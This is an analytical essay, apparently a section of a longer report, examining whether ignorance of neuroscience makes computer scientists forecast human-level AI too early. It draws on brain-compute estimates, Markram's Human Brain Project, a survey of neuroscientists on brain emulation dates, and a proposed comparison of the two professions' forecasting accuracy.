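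The economy has also changed less than benchmark scores have. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, thinks people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, but asks where the growth and job losses are. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, and says that he and most other forecasters expected this.

### Why one fast period favours optimists

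Todd's ranking matches how optimistic the groups already were. Superforecasters expected less progress than AI experts, and company leaders expected the most. When progress is fast, this order can appear even if no group knows more than another.

Suppose that at the start of each year, the evidence supports a forecast that some measure of AI will double twice that year. A cautious group always forecasts one doubling, a balanced group two, and an optimistic group three. Half the years turn out fast, with three doublings, and half slow, with one.

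| Group | Error in a fast year | Error in a slow year | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (forecasts 1) | 2 too low | 0 | 2 |
| Balanced (forecasts 2) | 1 too low | 1 too high | 1 |
| Optimistic (forecasts 3) | 0 | 2 too high | 2 |

The balanced group is the most accurate over time, but never in any single year. Anyone who graded only a year of fast progress would tell people to trust the optimists, who predict fast progress every year.

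The selection effect that AI Impacts described among researchers may also apply to company leaders. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI at Cambridge University, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work for a company that invests heavily in them.

Outside Todd's 18 months, Open Philanthropy analyzed an earlier Metaculus tournament with money prizes and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks then too. This makes it less likely that cautious forecasters merely had one unlucky period. But more optimism would not have improved every forecast, even for 2025. According to AI Futures Project, participants in a survey about that year expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best result was 81%. The same people underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

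## The argument that computer scientists know too little about the brain

Some critics attribute predictions that human-level AI will arrive soon to ignorance of the brain rather than to optimism or money. They think forecasters with a background in computing don't realise how complicated the brain is, or how little anyone understands it.

The science journalist John Horgan argued in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* that neuroscientists can't build a working copy of the brain because they don't know which features a simulation needs and which it can leave out. They also don't know how the brain encodes information. It may use many codes that change with experience, unlike a computer's single fixed machine code. Horgan compared computer simulations of the brain to the "planes" that islanders in Melanesia built from palm fronds and coconut shells after Japanese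 and American troops had occupied their islands in the Second World War. These looked something like aircraft but couldn't fly.

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later founded a brain research institute, set out the argument more systematically in 2011. He was answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected superhuman AI by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that scientists could get the software in three ways: by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. He thought a detailed understanding by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science.

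Allen and his co-author, Mark Greaves, expected the opposite because of what they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their argument that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find in its neurons, so the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more.

The biologist P. Z. Myers was ruder in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, which attacked Kurzweil's reported prediction that people would reverse-engineer the brain by 2020. Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, not one, and had meant only the brain's basic principles. Myers answered in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010) that the timescale made no difference, because Kurzweil had given no reason for any date except exponential growth. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) accepted that technology as a whole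 advances roughly as Kurzweil describes, but not that anyone can predict the obstacles and breakthroughs in a single field.

Applied to today's forecasts, the argument has three steps:

- People who expect human-level AI soon know little neuroscience.
- Building human-level AI requires an understanding of the brain, which scientists are nowhere near.
- Their dates are therefore too early.

Knowing too little about the brain could explain why a computer scientist's forecast is wrong, but it can't show that the forecast is wrong. If human-level AI requires a theory of the brain that will take fifty years to develop, a forecast of 2030 is too early even if a neuroscientist makes it. A forecaster who knows nothing about neurons may still be right if no such theory is needed.

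### What the forecasters studied

Several of the best-known people who predict human-level AI soon have studied the brain or the mind. Hassabis has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience from University College London, where he researched memory and imagination. Amodei wrote his doctoral thesis at Princeton on the biophysics of neural circuits. Legg worked at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit before co-founding DeepMind with Hassabis. Hinton has a first degree in experimental psychology and later became the Gatsby unit's first director.

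Other near-term forecasters have no training in neuroscience. Altman studied computer science and left university without a degree, Musk has degrees in physics and economics, Karpathy has a doctorate in computer science, and Kokotajlo was a doctoral student in philosophy. Their forecast dates overlap with those of Hassabis and Amodei.

The sceptics' backgrounds vary just as much. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, but LeCun and the roboticist Rodney Brooks both have doctorates in computer science. Brooks was one of ten people interviewed for IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017). He expected to wait well over 100 years for machines as intelligent and conscious as people, whereas Kurzweil, who also studied computer science, said 2029.

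These people show that someone can know a good deal about the brain and still expect human-level AI soon. But they are famous individuals rather than a representative sample, so they can't show whether knowing neuroscience changes the date people forecast on average.

The critics' description fits ordinary survey respondents better than it fits the company heads. In Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012–2013, 107 of the 170 respondents gave computer science as their main discipline, 14 gave psychology or cognitive science, and only three gave biology, physiology or neuroscience, according to the results on the website of the Philosophy and Theory of AI conference. But AI researchers in surveys generally name later dates than the company heads. If ignorance of the brain were the main cause of early forecasts, one would expect Hassabis and Amodei to name later dates than the typical AI researcher.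 Both men also run companies that sell AI, so their early forecasts don't show that neuroscience makes people optimistic.

A defender of the argument could reasonably say that a doctorate from fifteen years ago doesn't count for much, or that research on neural circuits reveals little about language and planning. But the same standard would disqualify some of the critics. Allen made his career in software and Horgan in journalism. Horgan was also arguing partly against neuroscientists, Terry Sejnowski and Henry Markram, so his complaint can't have been that his opponents lacked the right degree.

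### Reasons to think AI needs a theory of the brain

Most of the argument concerns what brains can do that machines can't. People learn from far fewer examples. The Go program that beat Lee Sedol had probably played about 2,000 times as many games as he had. People also keep learning throughout their lives. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, an article from the technology company Galois, points out that the brain grows new connections and even some new neurons as it learns, while training a neural network changes only the weights of existing connections.

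A forum essay, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists six problems that researchers must solve first: continual learning, learning from little data, hierarchical planning, learning from video, generalization and reliability. The essay claims that large language models have made no progress on any of them. This is hard to believe for reliability, since the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time has grown to hours. Hassabis also thinks that continual learning, memory and planning need more work, but he disagrees with the essay about how long this will take and still expects AGI by 2029.

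The brain also runs on only about 20 watts, but failing to match that efficiency may not delay human-level AI much. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that used 10 kilowatts, 500 times as much power as a brain, would cost $1 an hour in electricity. Excluding the price of the chips, it could still be cheaper than most workers in rich countries.

Another difference is the complexity of single neurons. A standard artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total passes a threshold. One such neuron can't compute XOR, which requires it to switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on, because if either input alone passes the threshold, both together will too. Galois cites a 2020 experiment on human brain tissue that suggests a single biological neuron can compute XOR.

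Biological neurons differ in other ways. Their output depends on recent inputs, as Stone explains, while a standard artificial neuron has no such memory. They also come in many types. (Galois says that a single region of the visual cortex contains 50 types of one class of neuron, but the paper it cites is about the spinal cord.) Glial cells, which scientists once thought only supported neurons, also seem to take part in learning, and neural networks have no equivalent.

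The complexity of biological neurons doesn't prove that engineers need a theory of the brain. Three connected artificial neurons can compute XOR, so engineers might compensate by using more of the simple ones. The critics need the stronger claim that the brain's intelligence depends on some principle that more units and more training won't reproduce.

Galois suggests where such a principle might be found. Neuroscientists know a lot about individual neurons and a fair amount about which brain regions do what, but they have few theories of how circuits of neurons produce language or complex reasoning. The common ways of scanning living people are too coarse to show those circuits. More invasive methods work on animals, which don't have language. If human-level AI depends on understanding these circuits, it is probably a long way off.

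### Progress without such a theory

Most recent progress in AI did not depend on a theory of the brain. Engineers train neural networks with backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each connection to reduce the network's errors. According to Stone, researchers generally think it implausible that brains learn this way. He also distinguishes scientists who want machines that think like people from technologists who only want machines that solve a problem. For technologists, a method that differs from human thinking can be an advantage. For example, a program that learned Go by playing itself found strategies that no human teacher would have shown it.

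Machines went on to write essays, code and mathematical proofs, in many cases years or decades earlier than AI researchers had expected. They did this even though scientists had not worked out how the brain does any of them. Horgan's islanders copied the look of a plane without its function, whereas today's AI companies have built systems that perform many of the brain's functions without looking much like a brain.

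Galois offers a similar comparison, although most of its article argues for more neuroscience. The first car makers wanted to replace the horse, but they probably spent little time studying horse physiology. The analogy holds only in part, because a car doesn't do everything a horse does, such as climb a rocky path or live on grass. HLMI means doing every task, so the success of unbrainlike systems at many tasks doesn't guarantee that they can do the rest.

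Understanding the brain may also help researchers build human-level AI, even if it isn't necessary. Artificial neural networks began as a simplified model of neurons, and some image-recognition networks borrow ideas from the visual cortex. If neuroscientists discovered how people learn from so few examples, engineers might copy the method and reach human-level AI sooner. A forecaster who knew more neuroscience could therefore have a reason to name an *earlier* date.

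Müller and Bostrom's respondents took the idea of a contribution from brain research seriously. They could choose several approaches that might contribute to human-level machine intelligence. The PT-AI page gives these results:

| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
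| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |

Large language models combine neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, each of which got fewer votes than computational neuroscience. The survey respondents may still prove right, because they were asked about a goal that nobody has reached. But choosing neuroscience as one useful approach among several is a much weaker claim than saying AI can't succeed without it, and 58% didn't choose it at all.

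People who think AI must follow the brain tend to forecast distant dates as a result. In IEEE Spectrum's interviews, the economist Robin Hanson expected computers as capable as the brain within a century or so if people manage to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if they don't. Copying even a tiny brain is hard. Scientists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, while a human brain has about 86 billion. There would be good reason to dismiss a forecast of 2030 if emulation were the only fast route, but Allen's list also included building something equivalent from scratch, which is roughly what AI companies are trying to do. His argument therefore needs a separate reason to think they will fail.

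### A claimed proof that learning won't work

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, including van Rooij and Guest, said they had proved that nobody can create human-like AI by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. They don't rely on facts about neurons, and they accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation.

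They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future. She also has perfect data, in the form of pairs of a situation and something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of human-like ones in situation *s*, her program *A* must satisfy

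Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*),

where *n* is the length of the description of a situation, and *ε*(*n*) is a small margin that may not shrink too fast as *n* grows. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like, chance is 1%, so a program that is right a little more than 1% of the time could pass. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time she tries.

The proof links her task to a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be hard. The problem is to decide, from random examples of a yes-or-no question, each with its answer, whether some short, fast program always gives the right answer or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

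Suppose a fast method existed for Ingenia's task. Someone could give it the examples and test the program it produces on new ones. If the program did better than chance, a perfect program must exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, a perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which computer scientists believe is impossible. If they are right, no fast method for Ingenia's task can exist.

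Problems of this type can become impractical to solve as they grow. If the work doubled with each extra bit in the description of a situation, a 20-bit description would require about a million steps. A 300-bit description, or about 40 characters of text, would require 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-level AI is astronomically unlikely in the next few decades, and that any AI built in that time will be at best a "decoy".

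In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in the proof. The proof works only if Ingenia's method must succeed on *any* data that a computer could efficiently generate, but she only needs it to work on human behaviour, which is full of regularities. A person's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Van Rooij and colleagues did not show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

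Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with image classification. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would also show that no machine could learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A neural network learned to do so in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

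Guerzhoy considers whether the proof could be repaired by pointing to human behaviour that no machine could learn to predict, such as encrypting a message by hand with a secret key. The machine's failure would be weak evidence about its intelligence, because nobody else could predict the result without the key either. A better proof would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and account for the fact that particular designs learn particular kinds of data well. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machine learning *can* produce human-level AI.

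His objection succeeds, but even without the gap, we could infer little about dates from the theorem, for two more reasons. First, it describes what happens as situations become more and more complex, but doesn't specify how complex they must be before learning fails. Chatbots' answers to ordinary questions are already far more like people's than random strings of characters would be, and the theorem can't show that the situations people face at work are too complex for them. Second, the theorem is about imitating people, while HLMI requires machines to do tasks better and more cheaply than people, which they might do in ways quite unlike ours.

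Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues from evolution that if producing creatures with human-level language were intractable, then either a widely held assumption in computer science is false or something extraordinarily unlikely happened on Earth. This argument is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution didn't have to imitate an existing species from samples of its behaviour. Guerzhoy also finds that many sceptical arguments, including LeCun's, amount to a claim that language models can't learn some ability from a feasible amount of data. That claim may be true, but it hasn't been proved.

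### The brain's computing power

Some forecasters with a background in computing do use facts about the brain. They estimate how many operations a second it performs and when computers will be able to do as many. In the 1990s, Moravec started with the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A computer vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina's processing tissue, so scaling up by weight gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

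A more common method is to count signals between neurons. Stone's figures of 86 billion neurons with about 7,000 connections each give 6 × 10¹⁴ connections, so one signal a second through each would be 6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Horgan, in Scientific American, says the usual result is at least 10¹⁵. In IEEE Spectrum's interviews, Nick Bostrom suggested perhaps 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁸ for the cortex alone. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that 10 billion brains together probably couldn't do more than 10³⁰, or 10²⁰ each.

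Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, after interviewing neuroscientists and other experts. He estimated that the brain sends 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second and that a computer would need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹.

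Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work in a 2020 forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A brain's speed alone isn't enough to estimate how much computing it takes to *train* a machine, so Cotra compared several possibilities. They ranged from the amount a brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, to the amount all nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Her median date was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

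In a simplified example, uncertainty about the brain moves the date of human-level AI by about six years. The example assumes that training such an AI takes as many operations as a brain performs in its first 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Carlsmith's range then gives 10²² to 10²⁶ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year, it takes log(10,000)/log(5) ≈ 5.7 years to cover that difference.

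This is surprisingly little, given how much neuroscientists disagree. If single neurons turned out to need 1,000 times as much computing power as forecasters had assumed, the date would move by only 4.3 years. The result depends on fast growth, though:

| Growth in computing power | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 5.7 years |
| Threefold a year | 8.4 years |
| Twofold a year | 13.3 years |
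| Tenfold every five years | 20 years |

The last row is Schmidhuber's figure for how fast the computing available on a fixed budget grows. Fivefold growth is close to the recent rate for the largest models, but companies have achieved it largely by spending more. Over 5.7 years, cheaper hardware would increase computing about 14-fold at Schmidhuber's rate, so spending would have to grow about 700-fold to make up the rest, for example from $1 billion on a training run to around $700 billion.

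The example also relies on the assumptions that the training needed is proportional to the brain's speed and that someone will have the right software as soon as the computing power is available. The training assumption matters more than the details of neurons, because going from Cotra's estimate for a childhood to her estimate for evolution would take another 24 years, even if fivefold annual growth continued.

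Critics such as Horgan and Allen mainly reject the assumption about software. If nobody knows how the brain encodes information, a computer that performs as many operations as the brain may still do nothing intelligent. Horgan also doubts the estimates of how many operations the brain performs, because counting signals may miss other levels at which it processes information. Bostrom expected hardware to catch up before long, but agreed that progress in algorithms was harder to predict.

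Events have supported the critics on this point. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, above the low end of the example, and that the largest training runs of 2025 took more than 10²⁶, above the high end. Human-level AI by the HLMI definition still did not arrive. Either the brain does more computation than Carlsmith's range allows, or today's methods learn less efficiently than a child does, or human-level AI requires more than computing power. Cotra had allowed for inefficient learning, which is one reason her forecast was much later than this simple calculation suggests.

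The estimates may also be too high for some kinds of work. They are for a machine that could match the brain at everything, given the right software, but a particular task may need far less computing power. A pocket calculator outperforms every human brain at arithmetic, and Stone mentions that a bee can do complex things with only about 100,000 neurons. A forecaster can't tell from the brain's total computing power how much a machine would need to do an accountant's job.

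## What neuroscientists have forecast

Neuroscientists' forecasts could help show whether knowing about the brain makes people better at forecasting AI, but few of these forecasts can be checked. The best known are about copying a brain inside a computer, which is a different goal from human-level AI. In the most famous case, a neuroscientist expected success far too soon, and many of his colleagues said so at the time.

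### Markram's ten-year deadline

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a conference in Oxford that building a human brain in a computer was not impossible. "We can do it within 10 years," he said in the talk, *A brain in a supercomputer* (2009), and he promised that a hologram would address the conference in 2019 if the project succeeded. By then he had spent 15 years dissecting the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and his Blue Brain project in Lausanne had simulated a small column of a young rat's neocortex.

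Critics objected that nobody could measure the brain's 100 trillion connections. Markram (2012) replied in *Scientific American* that this was unnecessary, because a brain grows by following rules and a computer programmed with those rules could fill in most of the connections. A chart in the article, titled "More Computer = More Brain", gave dates for each stage. The last column is calculated from the multiples in the chart.

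| Stage | Date | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One column of rat neocortex | 2008 | 10,000 |
| 100 columns | 2011 | 1 million |
| Complete rodent brain | 2014 | 100 million |
| Complete human brain | 2023 | 100 billion |

In 2015 Blue Brain released a simulation of 30,000 rat neurons, according to *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019). To match the chart, the number of simulated neurons had to grow 10,000-fold between 2008 and 2014, but by 2015 it had grown threefold.

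The chart tied each stage to the speed of the computers available, but computers were not the main obstacle. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, is holding back better models. A leading neuroscientist seems to have made much the same mistake that critics usually accuse computer scientists of making, which is to assume that enough computing power will produce a brain.

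Another neuroscientist, Sebastian Seung, described the data that brain simulations lacked in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. A simulation needs a wiring diagram of the brain and a model of each type of neuron. Blue Brain had detailed models of neurons but no wiring diagram of the neocortex, so it assumed that connections form at random where the branches of two neurons touch. Researchers had already found exceptions to this rule. Scientists knew the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* but had no good models of its neurons, and nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system.

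Seung also complained that Markram had no clear criterion for success. Anyone can solve a huge number of equations on a computer and claim that the result is like a brain.

### What the Human Brain Project delivered

In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project for a grant of up to €1 billion over ten years. Markram again said he could simulate a human brain within a decade, so in about four years his forecast date had moved from 2019 to 2023.

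Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. It had received €607 million and employed about 500 scientists. They made detailed maps of about 200 brain regions, including a model of part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons, and began a trial of personalised brain models to guide epilepsy surgery. They also built EBRAINS, an online platform where other researchers can find data and run simulations.

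An expert panel that reviewed the project for the European Commission was much more positive. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) say the project's specific objective was to build a research infrastructure, which it did. But they also quote the original proposal, which aimed "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", and they acknowledge that nobody yet fully understands the brain. The project narrowed its goals after a mediation between its leaders and their critics. The project may well have been a good use of money by its later goals, but Markram's forecast has to be graded against what he originally said, and by that standard it failed.

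Political resistance, which Markram blamed for slowing the project, can't explain much of the first failure. His critics published their open letter in July 2014, and he lost his place in the leadership in 2015. By then a complete rodent brain was already due, and his team still needed to model thousands of times more neurons than it had.

Many neuroscientists had doubted him from the start. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* described an uproar among them when the project won its grant, and several hundred signed the 2014 letter, which called the project badly conceived. This is some evidence that knowing about the brain helps people judge forecasts about brain simulation, but it is weaker because the critics gave no probabilities and had something to gain. The letter followed a decision to cut much of the project's cognitive neuroscience research, after which 18 laboratories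 left, and other neuroscientists could have used the grant money.

Markram also had an incentive to exaggerate. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved, doubted that the project would have won its funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". Neuroscientists who need grants may exaggerate for the same reason as company heads who need investors.

### Sejnowski's optimism and Horgan's reply

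Terry Sejnowski of the Salk Institute is another neuroscientist with a reputation for optimism about artificial brains, partly because John Horgan, in the reply that compared brain simulations to palm-frond planes, said Sejnowski had predicted they were imminent. Sejnowski was more cautious in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* (2010). He wrote that "some" people expected the first results of reverse-engineering the brain within the decade and that this was becoming more plausible, but he gave no date of his own for a complete brain. He expected the simulations then planned to resemble at best "a baby brain, or perhaps a psychotic one". The uses he had in mind included cars that share information about the roads and power grids that adjust themselves.

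Horgan was right that nobody would build an artificial brain by 2020. Sejnowski could say that he was right too, since neural networks, which borrow loosely from the brain, learned to classify photographs in 2012 and soon did much more. But almost any progress would fit a phrase as vague as "the first wave of results".

Sejnowski's article also contains a small comparison between a neuroscientist and a computing researcher. In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain. His model neurons were very simple, while Markram's had branches and ion channels, the molecules that produce a neuron's electrical signals. Markram wrote to IBM that Modha's work was a "hoax" and a "scam". Yet Modha expected that by 2019, the year of Markram's own deadline, the most powerful supercomputer could run a basic model of a human brain as fast as a real one works. The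 two men disagreed bitterly about how much biology a model needs, and it made no difference to the date. (Modha's forecast was easier to fulfil, because it was about what a computer could run and not about whether the result would behave like a brain.)

The neuroscientists who criticised Markram in these articles didn't say when they expected human-level AI, so nobody can score them on it. Marcus, the cognitive scientist, forecast something close to it. He told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that machines could take 20 to 50 years (until 2037 to 2067) to read, understand and reason about new situations as fluently as people. Brooks, who trained as a computer scientist, expected to wait well over a century, but his target included consciousness, which may explain part of the difference.

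### A survey of 312 neuroscientists

A survey gives a better idea of what ordinary neuroscientists think than a few famous disputes do. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Most questions were about how the brain stores memories, but one section asked when somebody would achieve whole brain emulation, defined as a digital version of a brain that copies its internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's.

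For each of three species, respondents gave the years by which they thought an emulation of at least one individual would exist, with 10%, 50% and 90% confidence. The table shows the median answers.

| Species | Neurons | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 86 billion | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

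The dates are approximate because respondents had to choose the closest of 12 answers: 2025 to 2095 in steps of ten years, then 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". The median answer for a human emulation, 2125, could therefore mean any date from about 2110 to 2137, while the median for a mouse, 2065, could mean any date from 2060 to 2070.

The range from 2075 to 2200 shows how unsure a typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed. Other results suggest that they disagreed a lot. About 10% of them gave human brain emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening. Respondents also estimated the chance that a brain preserved by the best existing method would keep enough information to decode at least some of its memories. Their answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median of 41% represents neither group well.

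The sample was also unusual. Only 33 respondents had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 came from the lists of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, whose members are probably closer to computer science than most neuroscientists. Response rates were 12% for the memory specialists and 7% for the conference group. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people with strong views on emulation had no special reason to answer. About a quarter of those who started didn't finish, and the questions about emulation came near the end, so the dates probably come from about 230 people.

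On the question about preserved brains, the memory specialists' median was 30% and the conference group's was 50%, but there were so few specialists that the difference could easily be chance. Neither self-rated expertise in memory nor expertise in modelling neurons was significantly related to the answers. Respondents' own estimates strongly predicted what they thought other neuroscientists would say, so many of them probably didn't realise how divided their field was.

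Researchers who work on emulation expect it sooner. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, a May 2026 article on an international group's report, says that human brain emulation is probably a few decades away. It puts emulation of the fruit fly and larval zebrafish brains three to eight years away, between 2029 and 2034. That is at least a decade earlier than the surveyed neuroscientists' date for a worm with 302 neurons, even though a fruit fly has about 140,000.

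The worm may be harder in some ways, because nearly all its neurons belong to different types and are difficult to record from. But the pattern also resembles the one among AI researchers, where those who work on AGI expect it sooner than their colleagues do. The forecasts for the fly and the zebrafish are among the few from neuroscientists that should be scorable within ten years, if someone first defines a full emulation.

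### Emulating a brain and matching its abilities

Zeleznikow-Johnston and his co-authors didn't ask neuroscientists about human-level AI, so the neuroscientists' date of 2125 isn't a forecast of it. In December 2024, two months after that survey ended, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. The 83-year gap between the two dates doesn't show that neuroscientists expect human-level AI later than AI researchers do.

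An emulation must work the same way as the original brain. *Biostasis*, a review of research on preserving people, explains that an emulator copies a system's internal causes, while a simulation needs only to produce the same outputs. HLMI requires even less resemblance, because a machine can do a task better than a person without doing it the same way. Max Schons, who led the report that the Allen Institute describes, says that language models are in a sense brain simulators, since they reproduce some human behaviour, but that their architecture differs from the brain's.

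The surveyed neuroscientists expected the worm to be emulated in 2045, three years after the date AI researchers gave for machines that can do every human task. Emulating the worm is difficult because scientists must find out what each of its neurons does, not because of its intelligence.

A working emulation of a person would show that machines can match human thinking, so human-level AI can't arrive later than such an emulation, though it can arrive much earlier by another route. Someone who shares the survey's median dates should therefore give human-level AI at least a 10% chance by 2075 and at least a 50% chance by 2125. They could also consistently give it a 90% chance by 2035.

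Even these minimums depend on how human-level AI is defined. The Allen Institute says that emulating a human brain would take something like an entire data centre. If so, the first emulation would cost far more than a human worker, and it wouldn't count as HLMI, which must be cheaper.

The late date for emulation is weak evidence about what neuroscientists expect from AI. Machines that did every task better than people would also be better at neuroscience, so they would probably speed up work on emulation. A neuroscientist who expected HLMI in 2035 would need a reason, such as ethical objections or cost, to think that emulating a person would take another 90 years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* expects the price of mapping a neuron's connections to fall to about $1 by 2030, which would still put the cost of mapping a human brain at around $86 billion. The typical respondent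 may have doubted that HLMI was near, or may not have thought about AI when answering. AI researchers put HLMI and full automation of labour more than fifty years apart, so people's date for one event is an unreliable guide to what they think about another.

An older survey covered something closer to human-level AI. In 2005 William Bainbridge reported estimates from 26 people who had contributed to reports on how nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science might combine. They estimated when people would have the knowledge and the computers to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". Their median estimate was 2085, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*.

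This is decades later than the dates that AI researchers gave in 2012 and 2016. The respondents weren't mainly neuroscientists. Most seem to have worked in government, national laboratories, universities and companies, on many different subjects, and few worked on AI. With only 26 people and no comparison group, the survey can't show whether their backgrounds made their date later. "Functionally equivalent" could also mean anything from doing the same jobs to having the same inner workings.

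### How to compare the two professions directly

None of these forecasts shows whether neuroscientists predict AI better than computer scientists do. The XPT and LEAP had no group of neuroscientists, and the 2024 survey of neuroscientists had no group of computer scientists. A direct test would ask both professions the same questions at the same time, with fixed rules for resolving them, and compare their Brier scores.

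The organisers would have to measure what people know as well as what they do for a living. Hassabis, for example, would count as a neuroscientist by his doctorate and an AI researcher by his job. Short exams in neuroscience and machine learning would show whether people who know more about the brain forecast better than others with the same knowledge of machine learning. The organisers should also compare people from similar regions, since region affects forecasts among AI researchers.

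Some questions should be about abilities that critics say machines lack because they don't work like brains. Forecasters might predict whether a system will learn a new game by 2029 from as little practice as a person needs, or keep learning in the same job for six months without losing older skills. Other questions should cover topics where neuroscience is of little help, such as AI companies' revenue. If neuroscientists beat other forecasters mainly on the first kind, their knowledge of the brain would be a likely explanation. They might just be more careful forecasters if their lead was equally large on both. Each kind should include some outcomes that most people expect and some that they doubt, so that a group can't win by always predicting slow progress.

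The test would need a lot of questions. Suppose the neuroscientists' Brier score is really 0.05 better on average, and the difference between the groups has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. For an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level, the organisers would need about (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.05)² ≈ 71 independent questions. If the errors on different questions had a correlation of only 0.05, 71 questions would give about as much information as 16 independent ones. A few dozen more language-model benchmarks wouldn't solve this, so the questions would have to cover different kinds of AI, such as robots and medical software, and continue over several years.

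Even if neuroscientists' forecasts were clearly more accurate than computer scientists', that wouldn't prove that neuroscience was the reason, because people who choose to study the brain may differ from computer scientists in other ways. An experiment could test this by taking several hundred computer scientists and teaching a random half of them neuroscience and the other half an unrelated subject for the same number of hours. Everyone would then forecast the same questions. If ignorance of the brain makes computer scientists' forecasts less accurate, the half that studied neuroscience should score better.
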